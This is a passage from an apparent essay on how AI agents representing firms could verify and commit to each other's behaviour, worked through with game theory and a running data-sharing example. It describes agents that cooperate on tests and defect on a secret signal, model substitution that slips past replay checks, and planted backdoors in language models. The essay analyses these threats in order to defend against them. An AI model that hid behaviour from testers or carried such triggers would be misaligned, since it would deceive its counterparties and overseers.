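An agent can also become more dangerous while its program stays the same, because modern agents pick up tools as they work. Zhou describes an agent that is certified for writing and testing code and then acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Attesting only the program would not detect this change. Zhou proposes including a hash of the full tool list in the certificate, so that adding a tool invalidates it. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so Alder could still replace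 the underlying tool without invalidating the certificate. If Alder doesn't want to reveal its tools, a more elaborate signature can prove facts about the list without showing it, but checking that signature takes 13.8 milliseconds instead of about 0.1.

If the hardware is unavailable, a verifier can replay recorded runs by giving the declared model the same input and settings and comparing the new output with the record. Suppose Alder has secretly substituted a model that behaves differently on a fraction *d* of inputs. The substitute passes *n* random checks with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. From this, Zhou derives that if all *n* checks pass, *d* is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*) with 99% confidence.

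| Clean replays | Largest share of inputs on which a substitute could still differ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 37% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 100 | 4.5% |
| 500 | 0.9% |

The limit applies to inputs like those in the sample. Alder needs to cheat only once, when Birch's data arrives, and 500 clean replays don't rule out a deviation that rare.

Replay also requires a model that gives much the same answer twice. Zhou measured this for nine models from seven providers, with a score of 1 meaning that outputs match character for character. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. For prose, Zhou had to lower the pass mark to 0.10. Outputs from different providers' models matched each other at 0.114 on average, so a substitute could often pass. The paper describes 0.114 as well below the pass mark, but it is above it. Zhou recommends combining four measures of similarity, which should help, but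 the method's reliability still depends heavily on the task and the model.

A zero-knowledge proof cryptographically shows that a computation ran correctly without revealing anything else about it, and it needs neither the special hardware nor the rerun. According to Zhou, proving a full run of a model takes about 120 seconds per interaction, which may be acceptable for a large deal but not for thousands of small ones.

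If Alder's agent works from another agent's output, Birch has to verify that agent too. Zhou proves that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines every agent after it. A replay can show that the later agents handled their inputs faithfully, but those inputs may have come from a model that nobody declared.

### Testing the agent on chosen inputs

Knowing for certain which model Alder runs is of little use to Birch if Birch doesn't know how that model behaves. Birch could send the agent a series of mock deals and see whether it keeps its side of them. If Birch has a full copy of the agent, it can also simulate the coming negotiation, with its own agent on the other side.

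Both methods can miss changes to an agent's behavior. Duclaux and colleagues show that undetectable changes undo cooperation, and they use testing as an example. If Birch sees only how the agent responds to certain test inputs, Alder can submit an agent that behaves well on those inputs and withholds on all others. Testing therefore deters cheating only if the agent can't tell a test from the real negotiation.

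Birch may find it hard to make a test look like a real negotiation, which contains things that Birch can't easily fake, such as Birch's actual data or a signed message from Alder's own server. Alder could instruct its agent to cooperate until it receives such a message. The agent wouldn't have to be able to recognise a test, because Alder would tell it when the deal was real.

### Proving what the agent does on every input

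To rule out a secret signal of this kind, Birch has to know what the agent does on every possible input. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general method can determine this for all programs. The theorem applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack.

No checker can always determine whether a program eventually returns "share". Suppose Birch had one. For any program *M*, Birch could write a new program that runs *M* and then returns "share". The new program returns "share" only if *M* finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

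The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but Birch can still prove things about a particular program, especially one that Alder has written to make the proof easy. DUPOC relies on this and withholds whenever it finds no proof.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out verifying a single run of a neural network whose input length is limited. The run always finishes and the number of possible inputs is finite, so Birch could in principle try them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different inputs of just 100 fragments, far too many to test. An agent that keeps notes, calls tools and runs without a time limit is closer to the general programs that the theorem covers. Alder could put a small, formally verifiable program between the network and the database, but Birch would then be checking each action instead of the agent.

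*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor in it, which is a hidden response to inputs that carry a secret signal. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from a clean version. For some simple types of network, access to the full weights and training data doesn't help either.

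*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns and colleagues, 2024) later extended the threat to transformers, the type of network behind language models, with backdoors designed so that even a defender who has all the weights can't trigger them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. However, its guarantees require the correct answers to have a simple mathematical structure, and nobody has shown that the correct answers in a negotiation do.

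These papers show what a determined trainer could do. They aren't evidence that ordinary agents contain backdoors, but they matter to Birch because a model with a backdoor would still pass attestation if it was the model Alder had declared. If Alder rents its agent, the developer could have planted the backdoor without Alder knowing.

### How sure Birch needs to be

Birch does not need proof that Alder's agent is a conditional cooperator if this is likely enough. Suppose that the agent is one with probability *q* and otherwise always withholds. Sharing then earns Birch 3*q* on average and withholding earns it 1, so sharing is better when *q* is above 1/3. The same threshold applied to the chance that Alder keeps its word.

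How much a test helps depends on how often a fake would pass it. Suppose *q* starts at 1/4, which is too low for Birch to share, and that a true cooperator always passes. If a fake passes half the time, a single pass raises *q* to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4, which is high enough for Birch to share. If a fake passes nine times in ten, Birch needs four independent passes before sharing. If a fake recognises every test and passes them all, *q* stays at 1/4 no matter how many tests Birch runs.

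Now suppose Alder's agent sometimes misreads Birch's. It recognises a sharing agent with probability *r* and mistakes a withholding agent for a sharing one with probability *f*. If *q* is the probability that Alder's agent is a conditional cooperator, Birch averages 3*qr* by sharing and 1 + 4*qf* by withholding. When *r* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1, sharing is the better choice only if *q* is at least about 0.43. At 0.8 and 0.2, the threshold rises to about 0.63. At 0.7 and 0.3, Birch should withhold even if it is certain that Alder's agent is a conditional cooperator, because that agent is too likely to misread Birch's.

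### Cooperation under partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues build a general model of programs that can only partly read each other. Each program receives a belief instead of its opponent's text. The belief lists the programs it might be facing and gives a probability for each. A "transparency map" determines which belief each possible opponent produces. The model reduces to an ordinary program game if the map always identifies the opponent with certainty, and to the original game if the map produces the same belief for every opponent, because the programs then get no information about each other.

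DUPOC can be adapted to this setting. For each program its opponent might be, the new version searches for a proof that the program would share with it. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it found a proof, and shares if the total reaches a threshold called its caution, such as 0.8. Unlike the original, this version can be exploited, because the actual opponent may be one of the programs it considered unlikely.

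The researchers gave all eight programs from their earlier analysis the same caution and varied how much each could learn about its opponent. They measured transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. In one set of experiments, programs were easy to confuse if they behaved alike, and in the other if their code was similar. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier analysis. If the opponent can only be a conditional cooperator or a program that always defects, these payoffs give a threshold of 1/3, as in the data-sharing deal.

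At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation became an equilibrium at a transparency of 0.14 when programs were confused with each other because they behaved similarly, and at 0.07 when they were confused because their code was similar. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so a transparency of 0.14 provides less than half of one answer's worth of information. At a caution of 0.8, the threshold for similar behaviour rose to 0.48. At a caution of 1, where a program requires certainty, full cooperation needed perfect signals in both cases.

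With a caution of 0.8 and signals about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. This single threshold depends on which answer is assumed to the open question about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

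The problem is probably harder than these numbers suggest. In the experiments, a signal is most likely to point to the program the player submitted, and wrong signals are more likely to point to similar programs. But Alder could deliberately choose a program that looks like a cooperator and isn't one. If Alder and Birch can both always find such programs, the theorem about undetectable changes applies and cooperation collapses, however informative the signals are otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues also acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and language models.

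### When simulation costs money

Full inspection is expensive, so Birch may prefer to check only some of the time. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn what the other will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant is honest, it earns $50,000, which she and Bobble split. If it isn't, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects to be cheated, so she turns the assistant down.

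Bobble now lets Alice simulate the assistant for $7,000. If she always did so, Bobble would never cheat, and the simulations would waste her money. In the new equilibrium, she simulates the assistant five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. The old equilibrium, in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away, still exists.

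If the simulation cost less, Alice would still simulate at the same rate, because that rate makes Bobble indifferent between honesty and cheating, and Bobble's payoffs wouldn't change. But Bobble would cheat less often, only 1% of the time if the simulation cost $1,000.

This kind of simulation doesn't help in the data-sharing deal as it stands. If Birch learned that Alder would share, Birch would do best to withhold and get 5. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can benefit both sides when it takes few resources and the only obstacle is distrust of the player being simulated. Here, Alder has just as much reason to distrust Birch.

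Suppose instead that Birch hands over its data first, and Alder's agent then decides whether to reciprocate. If Birch refuses, each firm gets 1. Simulating Alder's agent lowers Birch's payoff by *c*, but raises it by 1 whenever it catches a cheat, because Birch then refuses and gets 1 instead of 0. In the equilibrium with simulation, Alder therefore cheats with probability *c*. Birch simulates half the time, so cheating earns Alder an average of (5 + 1) / 2 = 3, the same as honesty. If *c* is 0.1, Birch averages 2.7. If *c* is 2/3, Alder is honest only 1/3 of the time, and Birch averages 1, the same as if it refused.

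Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. In another of the paper's examples, one partner proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. The other would keep her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Guessing the password is hopeless, and a wrong guess means jail, so ordinarily they go into business together. But if the first partner can easily simulate the second, he can learn the password and take her money. She expects this and declines, so neither earns the 100.

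All these results assume a perfectly accurate simulation that predicts even the outcomes of the agent's random choices. Kovařík and colleagues also warn that the other side might supply fake code or change the real code after sharing it.

### Revealing private information only to a committed counterparty

The password example suggests that Alder may have good reasons to keep its agent closed. The agent's files might contain the lowest price Alder would accept or a list of its customers. However, parties who keep their positions secret from each other often fail to agree.

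*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war. The first offers to divide a disputed territory without knowing whether the second country's army is strong or weak. If it thinks the army is probably weak, it will offer too little to satisfy a strong opponent, which will fight. A strong second country could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. The weak point is in one of two places, and the first country would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it won't attack unless it knows which is right. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two go to war.

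A conditional commitment can cover disclosure as well as action. The second country's device would reveal that country's secrets only if the first country's device is committed to the agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. If the first country submits any other device, it learns nothing and faces the harshest response available. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a version of the commitment folk theorem for such devices. Without verified disclosure, the theorem would cover only agreements in which nobody gains by lying about their private information, which excludes some efficient deals.

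Another program achieves this without requiring the other agent to run an exact copy. It extends Oesterheld's simulating program and cooperates outright with a small probability *e*, so a cheating program can gain a little. If *e* is 0.01, that gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. The programs have no access to their depth in the chain of simulations, because a program with that information could cooperate in the simulations and cheat in the real run.

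Conditional disclosure is difficult in practice because source code may contain the secrets it is supposed to guard. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy's code separate from the private information. They also suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they can read each other completely but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what each side's device allows them to reveal, and if one tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents. The original agents still have to show that the code in the box governs their own behavior, which DiGiovanni and Clifton list as an unsolved obstacle. They also doubt that independently trained neural networks will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

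Schlegel and Sun propose that an agent could commit to forgetting what it has seen. They describe a spy who wants to sell a list of names. The buyer won't pay without checking the list, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. The seller can safely let an AI agent check the list inside a sealed environment that erases the agent's memory unless the sale goes through. The environment has to guarantee that no copy survives elsewhere.

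Birch's agent could examine Alder's data in this way before the firms agreed to anything. If they then reached an agreement, Birch itself would receive the data, and erasing the agent's memory would no longer protect Alder from what Birch's staff might do with the data.

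## Whether the principal can change or withdraw the agent's instructions

An inspection shows Birch only what Alder's agent is like at the time. If Alder can swap it afterwards for one that withholds, with no loss to itself and without Birch noticing, the swap raises Alder's payoff from 3 to 5, so Birch should expect it and refuse the deal. Alder then gets 1 instead of 3 because it is able to cheat, even if it never meant to.

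Birch can deter the swap by making it unprofitable, even if it remains possible. If Birch notices a swap with probability *d* before sending its data, and then refuses the deal, swapping earns Alder 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*, on average. That is less than the 3 Alder earns without swapping if *d* is above 1/2. So it would be enough for Birch to repeat its check just before the handover slightly more than half the time, as long as Alder can't swap afterwards.

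*Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) treats the design of AI agents as a game between the parties the agents serve. It shows that the game's equilibria can be bad for everyone, and proposes bringing in a mediator. Economists have long studied what the parties can achieve without a mediator when their delegates are people, such as managers, lawyers and sales staff. In most of their models, a principal signs a contract that pays the delegate according to the outcome, and the delegate then plays the game. The contract has the same role as Alder's instructions to its agent.

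### Instructions that everyone can see

In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied the most favourable case, in which the contracts are common knowledge. They proved that every Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the game between delegates. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if every other outcome that is better for one player is worse for another. Mutual sharing in the data-sharing deal is an example. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if it doesn't rely on threats or promises that a player would abandon when the time came to act on them.

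A simple example shows why it helps for delegates to see each other's contracts. Suppose each firm pays its delegate a small fee if the two delegates take the same action. Both delegates can then share and collect their fees. If Alder instead pays its delegate to withhold, Birch's delegate sees that contract and withholds too, so Alder gets 1. When both firms pay for matching actions, it is also an equilibrium for both delegates to withhold, because their actions still match. Fershtman and colleagues' result is stronger because the good outcome is the only equilibrium under their contracts.

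In software, this case corresponds to a published program that Alder can no longer change, with nothing hidden that affects its behaviour. Alder doesn't have to commit to the program from the start, though. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studies two competing firms whose owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts until the contracts become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, and the owners can coordinate on many more outcomes, including the one that maximises their joint profit. By the same logic, Alder can revise its agent as often as it likes before Birch's final inspection, but revisions after the inspection are a problem.

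### Instructions that the other side cannot see

Alder might publish its program but keep the prompt secret. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, raises a similar problem in security games, where a defender protects targets against an attacker. The usual model assumes the attacker can learn how the defender behaves, and Conitzer asks what to predict if the attacker can observe only some aspects of that behavior. How much the secrecy matters for Alder depends on what the prompt controls. If the program is a general-purpose language model that will share or withhold as its prompt directs, publishing the program alone does not commit Alder to either.

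*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) examines contracts that are entirely hidden. If Birch can't see Alder's contract with its delegate, changing that contract doesn't change Birch's behaviour. Alder therefore has no reason to make its delegate cooperate, and will choose a contract that makes the delegate respond best to what Alder expects Birch to do. The Nash equilibrium outcomes, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, are the same as if the principals had played for themselves, so both firms withhold their data in the data-sharing deal.

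Katz's result applies if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing a delegate, and that the principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort. He expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. A firm may then include terms in the contract purely to motivate the delegate or share risk, and those terms may also commit the delegate towards outsiders. For example, rivals may guess correctly that a firm pays its sales staff on commission, because they know it would have to do so anyway.

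Software might have an equivalent. Suppose a developer trains its negotiating model to keep its word because most customers want this, and a version that cheats would be expensive to build. If Alder's agent runs on that model, Birch can expect it to be honest without seeing its prompt. This depends on how hard it is for a prompt to override the training, which Birch would have to establish for that particular model.

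Hidden contracts can have more effect in games where the players move in turn. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates this with a bargaining game in which a proposer makes either a low or a high offer. If the responder accepts the low offer, the proposer gets $5 and the responder gets $1. The high offer reverses these amounts. If the responder rejects either offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays without an agent will take $1 over nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

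Now suppose the responder hires a delegate. The proposer can see the delegate but not the terms of the contract. A tough contract pays the delegate for rejecting low offers and accepting high ones, while a weak contract pays for accepting any offer. If the proposer thinks the contract is tough with probability *p*, a low offer earns the proposer 5(1 − *p*) on average and a high offer earns 1. The high offer is at least as good if *p* is 4/5 or more.

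This game has two types of equilibrium. In one, the responder doesn't hire anyone, because the proposer would probably assume the contract was weak and still make the low offer. In the other, the responder hires a delegate, usually or always on a tough contract, and gets the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok find the second type more convincing. Hiring costs money, so a responder who hired a delegate on a weak contract would do worse than by playing in person. A proposer who meets a delegate should therefore infer that the contract is tough. The argument requires the total cost of hiring to be below the $4 at stake and assumes that nobody can renegotiate the contract after the game starts.

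Koçkesen's later paper, *Unobservable contracts as precommitments (2007)*, lets both players hire delegates. Hidden contracts can then support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game in which both players get more than they could secure by themselves. Some of these outcomes are better for both players than the subgame perfect one, so hidden contracts can help the players cooperate as well as threaten each other.

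Secret instructions can make a threat credible, but not a promise that the principal would later prefer to break. They therefore don't help Alder and Birch, even if Birch sends its data first and Alder's delegate then decides whether to reciprocate. The tough contract works in bargaining because the threat of rejection is enough to get the high offer, so the delegate never has to act on it. But Alder's delegate would have to keep a promise to reciprocate every time Birch shares, which lowers Alder's payoff by 2. If Birch can't see the contract, Alder will prefer one that pays the delegate to withhold. Mutual sharing is therefore not a Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game, and Koçkesen's results don't extend to it.

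### Changing the instructions in secret

Even the threat may fail if the principal can rewrite the contract during the game. *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) uses a similar bargaining game in which the responder's side gets 1 from a low offer, 2 from a high offer and nothing from a rejection. Suppose the delegate's contract favors rejecting low offers, and a low offer arrives. The principal and delegate would both prefer to replace the contract, accept the offer and divide the 1. The proposer foresees this and makes the low offer. If renegotiation is this easy, the contract has no effect, whether or not the proposer can see it.

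The threat to reject a low offer can survive if the principal doesn't know what the proposer offered. In the paper's example, the delegate collects whatever the game pays and owes the principal 2 after accepting an offer or 0.5 after rejecting one. Rejecting either offer leaves the delegate with −0.5, while accepting leaves it with 0 if the offer is high and −1 if it is low, so the delegate accepts only the high offer. After a low offer, the delegate would like to tell the principal about it and ask to pay less for accepting. But a delegate with a high offer could make the same claim, so the principal refuses to take less than 2. The proposer knows this and makes the high offer.

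This protection doesn't work in every game. In another example, two players both want to choose the same option, but each has a different favourite, and the proposer chooses first. The responder wants a delegate who will insist on the responder's favourite whatever the proposer does. This requires a contract that charges the delegate 2 for insisting and at least 3 for giving in. If the proposer picks the other option, the delegate loses 2 by insisting. The delegate can instead offer the principal a flat payment of 2.5 for permission to give in, and lose only 1.5. The principal was expecting 2, so 2.5 is better whatever the proposer did, and the commitment fails.

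Private information can also preserve some commitment when a contract can be renegotiated. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, describe a model by Dewatripont in which a firm signs a contract with a labour union to discourage a competitor from entering its market. The firm and the union can renegotiate after the competitor enters, but by then the firm has learned something the union doesn't know. This makes it harder to agree on new terms, so the original contract may still keep the competitor out.

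*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) models two principals who publicly announce their delegates' contracts and can then renegotiate them in secret. Each delegate has information that its principal lacks. The announcement can still influence the other side, and in this model the possibility of renegotiation is crucial to that effect. Whether the effect exists depends on how the delegates' actions interact, including whether a more aggressive move by one makes the other want to be more aggressive too, and on how each principal's welfare changes with the opponent's actions. The paper illustrates this with firms that compete by choosing quantities and firms that compete by choosing prices.

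All these frictions exist because the delegate is a separate party who may know things the principal doesn't and can refuse new terms. Alder's software agent usually has neither advantage, because Alder can read its logs and rewrite its prompt without its consent. Such an agent is closer to the case in which renegotiation has no friction, and the contract therefore has no effect, than to the cases in which some commitment survives. A company that replaces human negotiators with software may well lose commitment power unless it deliberately gives up some control over the software.

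Green (1992), in *Commitments with Third Parties*, showed that even if the original contract is visible and irrevocable, the principal can gain from a delegate only if it gives up further communication with that delegate or cuts the delegate off from the opponent. Otherwise all three bargain freely after the principal and delegate have signed, and the principal never does better than it could have done alone.

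Green shows that a contract with a delegate can benefit the principal only if the principal's or the delegate's payoff sometimes falls as their own share of the bargain rises. The opponent can exploit such a contract by offering the delegate another one on top of it, which leaves the principal worse off than with no delegate.

Alder could cut itself off from its agent by running the agent on a machine that no one at Alder can access, much as Schelling's principal puts distance between himself and his messenger. Alder could cut the agent off from Birch by letting the agent receive only offers in a fixed format, so that Birch cannot propose a side deal. In the data-sharing deal, Birch needs Alder to cut its own link to the agent, because Birch worries about what Alder might tell the agent to do.

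In a laboratory study, *Bargaining through agents*, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) found that bargaining was substantially less efficient when people used agents than when they bargained directly. They suggest this is why bargaining often breaks down in the real world but goes smoothly in experiments, where principals usually meet face to face. The study did not test whether secret contracts can make threats credible.

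### Seeing the instructions imperfectly

The difference between seeing an agent and not seeing it is less clear than in these models, because Birch's inspection may give the wrong answer. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of such an error can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

Suppose that Birch checks Alder's agent, decides whether to send its data, and then waits for the agent to reciprocate. The check gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. If Birch is certain that Alder has sent an honest agent, it will treat a bad report as an error and send the data anyway. But then Alder can send a cheating agent and get a payoff of 5. So there is no equilibrium in which Alder always sends an honest agent, and in the only equilibrium without randomisation, Alder cheats and Birch refuses to send its data.

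Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. When observation is only slightly noisy, his game always has a randomised equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation.

The data-sharing deal has such an equilibrium too. Birch always trusts Alder after a good report and sometimes after a bad one. Alder would always cheat if Birch always trusted it after a bad report, and would never cheat if Birch never did, but then Birch would know that every bad report was a mistake. Let *e* be the chance that the check is wrong. After a bad report, Birch is indifferent between trusting Alder and not if Alder's agent is honest with probability (1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*). Alder is indifferent between honesty and cheating if Birch trusts it after a bad report with probability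 (1 − 3*e*)/(2 − 3*e*).

| Chance that the check is wrong | How often Alder's agent is honest | How often Birch trusts after a bad report | Alder's average payoff | Birch's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 49% | 2.99 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 82% | 41% | 2.88 | 2.45 |
| 20% | 67% | 29% | 2.71 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 54% | 9% | 2.45 | 1.62 |

Small errors therefore reduce the firms' payoffs only slightly if they can reach this equilibrium. But if the check is wrong more than a third of the time, Alder does better by cheating whenever Birch might trust it, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears. The equilibrium in which Birch refuses exists at every error rate.

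It isn't obvious which equilibrium people would reach. *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2001) analysed Bagwell's example with a wide range of evolutionary and learning processes, and almost all of them allowed the outcome without a first-mover advantage. But experimental subjects behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens would predict. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), economics students played a game in which a leader earned 4.80 by committing successfully and 3.20 without commitment. The leader's commitment depended on the follower believing the signal, because both players would have chosen differently if the follower had ignored it.

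The researchers produced the noise by having students draw numbered chips from an urn. When 1% of signals were wrong, 13 of 20 leaders made the commitment in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. When 10% were wrong, the number who did rose from 7 to 14. In the noisier game, Bagwell's prediction looked plausible at first but became less accurate as the students gained experience.

A similar problem can arise when it is costly to observe the leader's action. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if a follower has to pay even a small amount to observe that action, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if it were unobservable. A follower who is already sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational.

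Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, doubt that these problems would arise often. People are rarely completely certain of someone's preferences or rationality, and any doubt about what the other party will do gives them a reason to look. Commitment can be valuable to the leader as long as observation has some value to the follower. This seems right for Birch, which is unlikely to be so sure of Alder's honesty that it sees no point in checking.

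But random errors are a much milder problem than secret changes. In the experiment, a leader's choice was final, and a chip drawn from an urn determined whether the signal was wrong. Alder, however, can replace the agent after even a perfectly accurate check. The report Birch receives would then have no connection to the agent that handles Birch's data. Neither a more accurate check nor the randomised equilibrium would help.

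### Keeping a way to correct the agent

Alder could rule out a swap by giving up all control over its agent once Birch has inspected it, but then Alder couldn't stop the agent from making a mistake, such as sending Birch the wrong files. AI safety researchers generally want agents to be corrigible, meaning that their principals can correct them or shut them down if something goes wrong.

Suppose that with probability *s*, the database turns out to contain customers' medical records, and sharing it would reduce Alder's payoff by *L*. If Alder locks itself in, its average payoff is 3 − *sL*. Without a deal it gets 1, so locking itself in is better only if *sL* is below 2. If *L* is 100, a 2% chance that the database contains medical records cancels out the benefit.

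An ordinary off switch would remove this risk, but it would also remove Birch's reason to trust Alder. If Alder can stop the agent after it receives Birch's data but before it sends Alder's, pressing the switch has the same effect as withholding the data and earns Alder 5. Alder would want to press it even when there is no emergency, so Birch has reason to distrust Alder without knowing whether an emergency will ever arise.

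The switch is a problem because it cancels only Alder's transfer. Suppose it cancelled both. Alder would then get 1 by stopping the deal and 3 by letting it go ahead, so it would stop the deal only if sharing lowered its payoff by more than 2. Birch would occasionally lose a deal, but it would never give up its data without getting Alder's. Since Birch can't take back data that Alder has already copied, neither firm should be able to read the other's data until both transfers are ready. After that, Alder can switch off its agent without affecting the deal.

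An update doesn't have to break the promise either. The firms could agree that any change to the agent suspends the deal until Birch has inspected the new version. Alder could then fix a security flaw at any time, though doing so would delay the deal. The machine running the agent would have to use attestation to report which version it is running at the moment of the transfer.

An override is harder to reconcile with a firm promise, because it lets Alder give the agent new instructions while it is running. If the agent obeys whatever Alder tells it, Birch learns little by inspecting its current instructions. Alder could restrict the override to a single command, "stop", whose effect Birch has already checked. Alder could also keep a broader override but have to pay 3 each time it is used. That is more than Alder can gain by cheating, but Alder will still pay it if sharing would do 100 worth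 of damage. Somebody outside the agent has to hold or collect the money.

Alder could also give the switch to the model's developer, which gains nothing directly from cheating Birch. But Alder might offer the developer part of the extra 2 to use the switch. A developer that serves thousands of firms probably has too much to lose from taking the bribe, though this is less certain when a single deal is very valuable. Birch must also trust the developer not to make changes for its own reasons.

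### Commitment power that the other side cannot see

Birch may not know how much control Alder has kept. Alder may have permanently destroyed its access to the agent, or it may have kept a hidden way in. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies parties that differ in this way and can't prove which kind they are. He calls the party that makes the promise (here, Alder) the "principal" and the party that relies on it (here, Birch) the "agent". In his main example, they are a debt issuer and an investor.

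The issuer offers an interest rate *r*, and the investor chooses an amount *i* to invest, which costs him *i* + *i*²/2. The issuer gains 2*i* from the investment and owes *i* + *ri*. If the issuer refuses to pay, a court gives its endowment to the investor, so the endowment measures the issuer's commitment power.

An investor who is sure of repayment earns *ri* − *i*²/2, which is highest at *i* = *r*. The issuer then earns *r* − *r*². With full commitment, the issuer would offer a rate of 0.5 and earn 0.25. But it would then owe 0.75, and an issuer with an endowment below 0.75 would rather lose it than pay. If the endowment is 0.39, the highest rate the issuer would honour is 0.3, because 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39. At that rate, it earns 0.21.

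Suppose that some issuers have an endowment of 0.39 and others have 0.9, and investors can't tell them apart. The stronger issuers would like to offer 0.5 and earn 0.25. But if investors took that offer as a sign of strength, a weaker issuer could make it too, receive an investment of 0.5, gain 1 from it and surrender its endowment. It would earn 0.61, compared with the 0.21 it gets honestly. Li proves that, however common strong issuers are, both kinds offer 0.3 and earn 0.21 in every equilibrium that meets a condition described below, so the stronger issuers gain nothing from their larger endowment.

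Li considers whether investors could charge for the average risk instead, using a case in which 80% of issuers are strong and the weak ones have an endowment of only 0.1. Every issuer offers 0.5, investors put in 0.2, and only the strong issuers repay. The strong issuers earn 0.1 and the weak ones earn 0.3.

A strong issuer can now offer a rate just below 0.2. If investors are sure it will repay, they will invest almost 0.2, nearly as much as before. The strong issuer then earns about 0.16 because it pays much less interest. A weak issuer would gain nothing from the lower rate, because it never pays interest, and would lose from the slightly smaller investment. Investors should therefore conclude that the new offer comes from a strong issuer.

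This reasoning is the condition in Li's theorem, and game theorists call it the Intuitive Criterion. Someone who sees an unexpected offer shouldn't attribute it to a party that would lose by making it, whatever the response, if another party could gain. Once strong issuers start to leave the old offer, investors stop trusting it and weak issuers have to follow. The only stable outcome is an offer that even the weakest issuer would honour, at a rate of about 0.09. Every issuer then earns about 0.08, which is less than either kind earned before, and investors are worse off too.

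| Smallest endowment that investors think possible | Interest rate | What every issuer earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 or more | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Evidence about commitment power therefore helps only if it rules out the weakest parties. Li applies this to credit ratings, where each issuer borrows on the terms that suit the weakest issuer in its rating band. Proof that Alder has no hidden access to its agent would be valuable, but a certificate showing that 99% of similar firms have no such access to theirs would be worthless.

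The result depends on investors reasoning as the Intuitive Criterion requires. Li considers this criterion one of the weakest standard conditions of its kind, but it selects the equilibrium payoff that every issuer likes least. He also notes that earlier papers on repeated relationships found the opposite, that private information about commitment power does matter. Firms that expect to deal with each other for years may therefore do better than his model suggests.

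The current data-sharing deal also gives Alder no way to vary its offer. Birch can therefore judge Alder by the average reliability of firms like it, so an unreliable Alder benefits from the good reputation of more reliable ones. If the firms could negotiate how much data each provides, a reliable Alder might promise slightly less, knowing that an unreliable one doesn't care how much it promises. If Li's argument applies here, the exchange would shrink until even the least reliable Alder would honour it.

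## Acting through a second agent or a successor

Suppose Alder has sealed its agent so that nobody can change it, and Birch knows this. The agent will share Alder's data if Birch's agent shares, as promised. But Alder also has employees, money and other software that are not part of the code Birch inspected.

Garrabrant's *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, a mathematical treatment of what an agent is, helps show what the commitment leaves out. It uses "subagent" for two relationships: a football player is a subagent of the team, and a person who has made a binding commitment is a subagent of their earlier self, because they have the same options minus the ones they gave up. The mathematics represents committing as deleting rows from a table of options.

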